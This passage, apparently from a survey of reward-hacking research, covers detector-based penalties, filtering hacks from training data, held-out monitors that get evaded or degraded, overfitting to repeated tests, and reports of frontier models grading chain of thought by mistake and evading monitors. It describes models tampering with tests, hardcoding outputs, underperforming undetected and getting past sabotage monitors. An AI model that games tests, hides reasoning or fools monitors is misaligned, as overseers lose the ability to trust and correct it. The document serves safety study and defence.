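Wu and Tang built their detector without any examples of hacking. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, in which one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in the model's activations across 60 such pairs to get a "shortcut" direction. They then trained small models on programming problems with a reward like Wong and colleagues', and scored each attempt by how far the model's activations pointed in that direction.

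Their method, Advantage Modification, penalises attempts that score above the average for their group. Despite the name, it changes the rewards before GRPO turns them into advantages. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt exceeds the group's average shortcut score. The additive version subtracts 2z from the reward. The multiplicative version multiplies the reward by

1 − 2 / (1 + e^(−z))

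Suppose a hack that earned 3.5 points has a shortcut score z of 1. The additive version leaves it with 1.5 points, still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. The multiplicative version reduces it to about −1.6, so hacking becomes worse than failing. A correct solution with the same shortcut score would lose just as much, so the method depends on correct solutions having low shortcut scores.

Wu and Tang compared both versions with two alternatives. One was a penalty based on the verdicts of a language-model judge that was given only a general description of hacking. The other was steering during generation, which removes the shortcut direction from the model's activations while it writes each training attempt but does not change the reward. They measured hacking when the model had access to the tests, and coding ability when it did not.

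| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacking | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacking | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering during generation | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

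The multiplicative penalty did best on both models and also reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% on Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% on Qwen3-8B. Hacking was still far more common than in Wong and colleagues' most successful penalty runs, and Phi-4-mini solved a smaller share of problems than the 15.2% it solved when trained without access to the tests.

Wu and Tang conclude that changing the training signal works better than steering. The table supports this only in part, because the additive penalty was barely better than steering and solved fewer problems on Phi-4-mini. The size of the penalty seems to matter at least as much as where it acts. Wu and Tang chose the penalty's strength using Phi-4-mini, which may make that model's results look better than they otherwise would. They didn't compare any of these methods with screening.

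In the paper's description of the method, the shortcut score comes from the last token of the prompt. But every attempt in a group has the same prompt, so they would all get the same score and no penalty would apply. The score presumably comes from the attempt itself, as it does in the paper's analysis of hacking.

### Removing hacks before reinforcement learning starts

Developers can also discard hacks from the examples they use to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one containing its solution and the other the test, so it can pass honestly or by changing the test or the problem. Because the researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, they know which passing attempts are hacks.

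The researchers first trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. After reinforcement learning, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked more than 96% of the time. It had not learned to hack when the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning alone.

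When they removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero throughout. The model solved about 78% of the problems without hacking, the best result of any correction they tried. Discarding hacks worked much better here than in Wong and colleagues' coding task, where perfect screening failed in four of ten runs. One likely reason is that o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a solution, so removing its hacks probably removed nearly all the examples of tampering. In the coding task, tampering also appeared in correct solutions, which the screen kept.

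Khalifa and colleagues also tried leaving the hacks in the examples and penalising hacking during reinforcement learning. An honest solution received a reward of 1, a failure 0 and a hack 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so a hack always received more than a failure. All three penalties still kept hacking below 20%, with larger penalties more effective, and honest performance continued to improve.

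The break-even calculation helps explain why such mild penalties could work. The detector checked whether a passing attempt had tampered with the files, so it made no mistakes. Honest work earned more reward on average than hacking once the model solved more than 1 − p of the problems, or 25% with the largest penalty, and this model could learn to solve most of them. The effect also extended to ordinary programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, where hacking among solutions that passed the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased.

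Filtering has the advantage that developers check each example only once, before training, while a penalty needs a detector throughout training. But filtering can't stop a model from discovering a hack on its own. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to hack without seeing any examples of hacking.

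## Does an evaluator kept out of training stay reliable?

When a policy discovers a hack on its own, developers rely on a detector to catch it. The case for keeping a detector out of training depends on it working as well on the trained model as it did before training. Sometimes it does, as with the separate probe in the *HACKTRACE* experiment. But training can also change the policy's behaviour in ways that make detectors outside the reward less reliable, and developers can make a test less reliable by repeatedly adjusting the training until the model passes.

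### One detector in the reward, five outside it

In 2026, researchers at Aether Research, an AI safety group, looked for the first of these problems. They trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems whose reward depended on a test the model could easily satisfy by hardcoding, which means returning the expected output without solving the problem. The reward was

task reward − λ × suspicion

The task reward was 1 for passing the test and 0 otherwise. Suspicion was a detector's score from 0 to 1. In most runs λ was 1.0, but in some it was 0.5, and in others it rose steadily from 0 to 1. A small length penalty also slightly favoured hardcoding.

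Policies that stayed honest never passed much more than 60% of the problems, so an honest policy with a suspicion score of zero would get an average reward of about 0.6. Hardcoding gets a higher reward than that only if its suspicion score is below about 0.4 when λ is 1.0, or below about 0.8 when λ is 0.5.

The researchers used six detectors. Four were language-model judges, based on a weak model (Haiku 3, with an AUC of 0.90 on example hacks) and a stronger one (DeepSeek-chat, 0.99). Each model had one version that read only the answer and another that also read the chain of thought. The other two detectors were probes. One was trained on honest solutions and hacks that people wrote for these same problems, and the other was meant to detect deception more generally. Except in control runs, which had no penalty, the researchers put one detector in the reward and used the other five only for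 measurement.

The researchers fed the policy's text to a frozen copy of the original model and probed that copy's activations, not the policy's. Unlike Wong and colleagues' probes, these could therefore lose accuracy only if the policy's text changed.

### Lower scores and lost separation

The Aether researchers distinguish two kinds of failure. A detector is evaded if it gives hacks lower scores than it used to, and degraded if it has become worse at separating hacks from honest work. Suppose a detector flags anything that scores above 0.5:

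| | Average score of hacks | Average score of honest work | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.10 | Most hacks |
| Evaded | 0.40 | 0.05 | Almost nothing |
| Degraded | 0.90 | 0.85 | Almost everything |

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make the evaded detector useful again, but no threshold would help the degraded one much. The researchers found that evasion spread between detectors more than degradation did, so they suggest that developers could often restore a held-out detector by resetting its threshold after training. To do that, however, developers need some reliably labeled examples of the trained model's hacks, which the detector was meant to find.

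They measured separation with a statistic called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = (average score of hacks − average score of honest work) / standard deviation

If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions of the same width, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A d′ of zero means an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

In the worst case reported, the reward included the weak judge that read both the answer and the reasoning. The strong judge that read the same material was not in the reward, but its d′ still fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUC from 0.996 to 0.810. If the judge's scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of honest solutions would have caught about 98% of hacks before training and only about 35% afterwards.

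The strong judge still rated hacks at least as suspicious as before, but it now rated honest solutions as more suspicious too, because the policy had started writing them in much the same way as its hacks. The weak judges and the probes ended with a d′ of about zero, because the weak judges rated none of the hacks as suspicious and the probes rated every solution as suspicious.

That run was unusually bad. Across the experiment, policies trained against strong judges rarely learned to fool them, and started hacking only when the penalty was very low. Training against a strong judge also seemed to make most of the other detectors better at separating hacks from honest work. Evasion of a weak judge transferred well to the other version of the same judge, but only mildly to the probes.

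Training against a probe degraded all the language-model judges, perhaps more than it degraded the other probe. This is a problem for developers who plan to train on one kind of detector and evaluate with another because the two seem unrelated. The researchers couldn't have predicted whether training against a probe would help or harm the judges.

Most of the detectors also degraded slightly in the control runs, in which no detector affected the reward. The researchers think this happened because the policy's answers changed as it hacked more. A detector calibrated on the original model's answers can therefore lose accuracy even when it is kept out of training.

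These results make it hard for developers to decide where to use their best detector. If they put it in the reward, they have to evaluate the model with weaker ones. In the few cases where hacks scored lower with a strong judge, their scores with the weak judges fell by at least as much, so the weaker detectors might not reveal the failure. If developers save the strong detector for evaluation and train against a weak one, they recreate the conditions of the worst run.

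These results come from a few dozen runs with one small model in one environment, and the researchers advise against trusting any particular correlation. Their averages for evasion and degradation include only runs in which the policy hacked more than 10% of the time at some point, so the averages apply only where a penalty had already failed to prevent hacking. The researchers also can't explain why the detector in the reward sometimes degraded less than those outside it. They think developers who train on judges and evaluate with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine. But they recommend that anyone who relies on a held-out detector have a theoretical or experimental reason to believe it will stay reliable under that particular training.

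It might be more useful to measure how often a held-out detector, used at the end of training, misses a model that has learned to hack. The researchers are considering this for future work. A detector could get somewhat worse at telling hacks from honest attempts and still catch every such model, because it is run on many attempts by each one. Even at 35% recall, it would flag about 35 of 100 hacks, compared with about five false alarms in 100 honest attempts.

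### Changing the training until the test passes

In the Aether runs, the detectors that degraded tended to do so gradually, so developers who check them several times during a run are more likely to notice than those who check only at the end. But the researchers warn that frequent checks can easily turn into optimising for the held-out detectors.

Suppose a team tests a model, finds too much hacking, changes the mix of training tasks, trains again and repeats the test. The test results influence the final weights through the team's decisions, even though they never enter the reward. Say the policy's true hacking rate is 10%, the test uses 1,000 cases, and the team tries 100 changes that don't affect that rate. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the lowest will be about 7.7% on average. The team might conclude that the change with the lowest rate helped, but a test on fresh cases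 would probably show about 10% again.

Statistics can limit this kind of error if the team decides on all the versions before seeing any results. For one version and n independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the measured rate being off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With k versions, the chance that any of the measurements is off by more than t is at most k times as large. Setting that total equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for t gives

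t = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With 100 versions, 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, t is about 0.064, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 measured rates are within 6.4 percentage points of the true ones. The margin is 4.3 points for a single version and 8.0 for 10,000. It grows slowly with the number of versions, k, because k appears inside a logarithm.

The formula no longer applies if the team uses each result to choose the next version. The team still tests only 100 versions, but the calculation has to include every version it might have tested had the earlier results been different. If the team learns only whether each version passed, its possible choices form a tree with two branches after every test, containing about 2^100 versions. Replacing k with that number gives a margin of about 19 points. If the team sees the exact score out of 1,000, there are 1,001 branches after every test,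 and the margin grows to about 59 points, which is almost no guarantee.

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, simulated data with random labels, where no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Repeatedly using the held-out data to choose variables produced an apparent accuracy above 60%. To prevent this, they proposed putting an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. If a result on the analyst's own data roughly matches the held-out result, the algorithm only confirms it. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The analyst learns much less about the held-out cases from each query, so the data stays useful for longer.

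A developer could get part of the same benefit by giving the test to a separate team that reports only a pass or a fail. But engineers can't fix a faulty training task if all they know is that the model failed. They could instead examine one set of cases in detail to repair the training, and save another set for the final decision.

These margins describe the worst case, and ordinary practice may be far from it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures as closely as they could to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. On the new test sets, the accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

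The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images, which is evidence against severe overfitting. Models that had done better on the old images often led by a larger margin on the new ones. If researchers had only been adapting their models to the old test sets, the later improvements should have shrunk or disappeared on new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Their evidence supports MacDermott's view that people overfit to a validation test much less than training overfits to its objective.

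But image benchmarks are an easier case than tests for reward hacking. Because an image has a known label, a model that gets more labels right is better at the task, whereas a hacking detector's verdict can be wrong. If a change in training teaches the policy to disguise its hacks, the measured rate of hacking falls on both old and new cases, and neither testing on new cases nor using Dwork and colleagues' algorithm will reveal the problem. Even with a million cases, the formula would guarantee only an accurate estimate of how often the detector flags a case.

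### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep out of the reward

Companies that train frontier models have mostly tried to reserve the chain of thought for monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should need before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines are that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, but should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

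OpenAI recommends training against visible hacking while keeping the model's reasoning as a separate source of evidence. The guidelines also call for live monitoring that catches most misaligned actions and can automatically pause a run. Pausing a run doesn't directly reward or penalise the policy. But if engineers change the training after each pause and resume once the alarms stop, they are repeating a test until the model passes.

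OpenAI's policy is to keep graders from seeing its models' chain of thought, but automated graders had access to it by mistake during reinforcement learning for some recent models. OpenAI said in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that the evidence made it less concerned about these incidents. It still expects that enough pressure on the chain of thought would make the reasoning harder to monitor, so it kept the policy and is working on better ways to prevent such mistakes. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed the evidence and, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

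Anthropic disclosed a similar error in its alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). The company said that code computing the reward could read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and that the problem also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Exposure doesn't prove harm, since a grader may have access to the reasoning without using it to compute the score. But a company can sincerely believe it is keeping the reasoning out of training and be wrong, so a claim that the reasoning was held out needs checking like any other claim about a training run.

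The chain of thought can also become less useful without any such mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

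Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI measured this control on more than 13,000 tasks in the system card, its longer report on the model. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to change how it reasoned 1.7% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning and only issued commands to its tools, so a detector that reads the chain of thought would have had nothing to examine.

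OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

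The drop in flags is hard to interpret because monitorability also fell. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of them. If Astra got 40 flags, it could have misbehaved in 50 tasks with the monitor still catching 80%, or in 100 tasks with the monitor catching only 40%. OpenAI's monitors also have access to the model's actions, so their recall needn't have fallen that far. Other tests in realistic browsing and computer environments also found fewer destructive or unauthorised actions. Both points make a real improvement more plausible, but nobody can calculate its size from the flags without knowing how the monitor's recall changed.

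OpenAI researchers expect the trend to continue, with more intelligent models being harder to monitor through their chain of thought. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) examines two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor: how well it can perform without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect.

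Mowshowitz's rule addresses a different problem. A company could follow the rule perfectly and still find that the chain of thought reveals less with each new model, because written reasoning becomes less necessary as models become more capable. Keeping a detector out of the reward removes one cause of its decline, but doesn't stop newer models from producing less evidence for it to detect.

Developers can at least measure the decline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The company also relies heavily on isolated training environments with no live internet access, because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment to prevent harm. Isolation can work without a detector that recognises bad intentions, though it can fail too.

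To measure how well a monitor works, developers need known examples of misbehaviour. They can get these by instructing the model to sabotage a task, then count how often the monitor detects it. They can repeat this with each new version of the model and use the results to reset thresholds. But a model may behave differently when it sabotages a task on instruction than when it does so unprompted. It has no reason to conceal the sabotage unless the developers ask it to, and if they do, the test measures how well the model can hide sabotage rather than how often it would without being asked.
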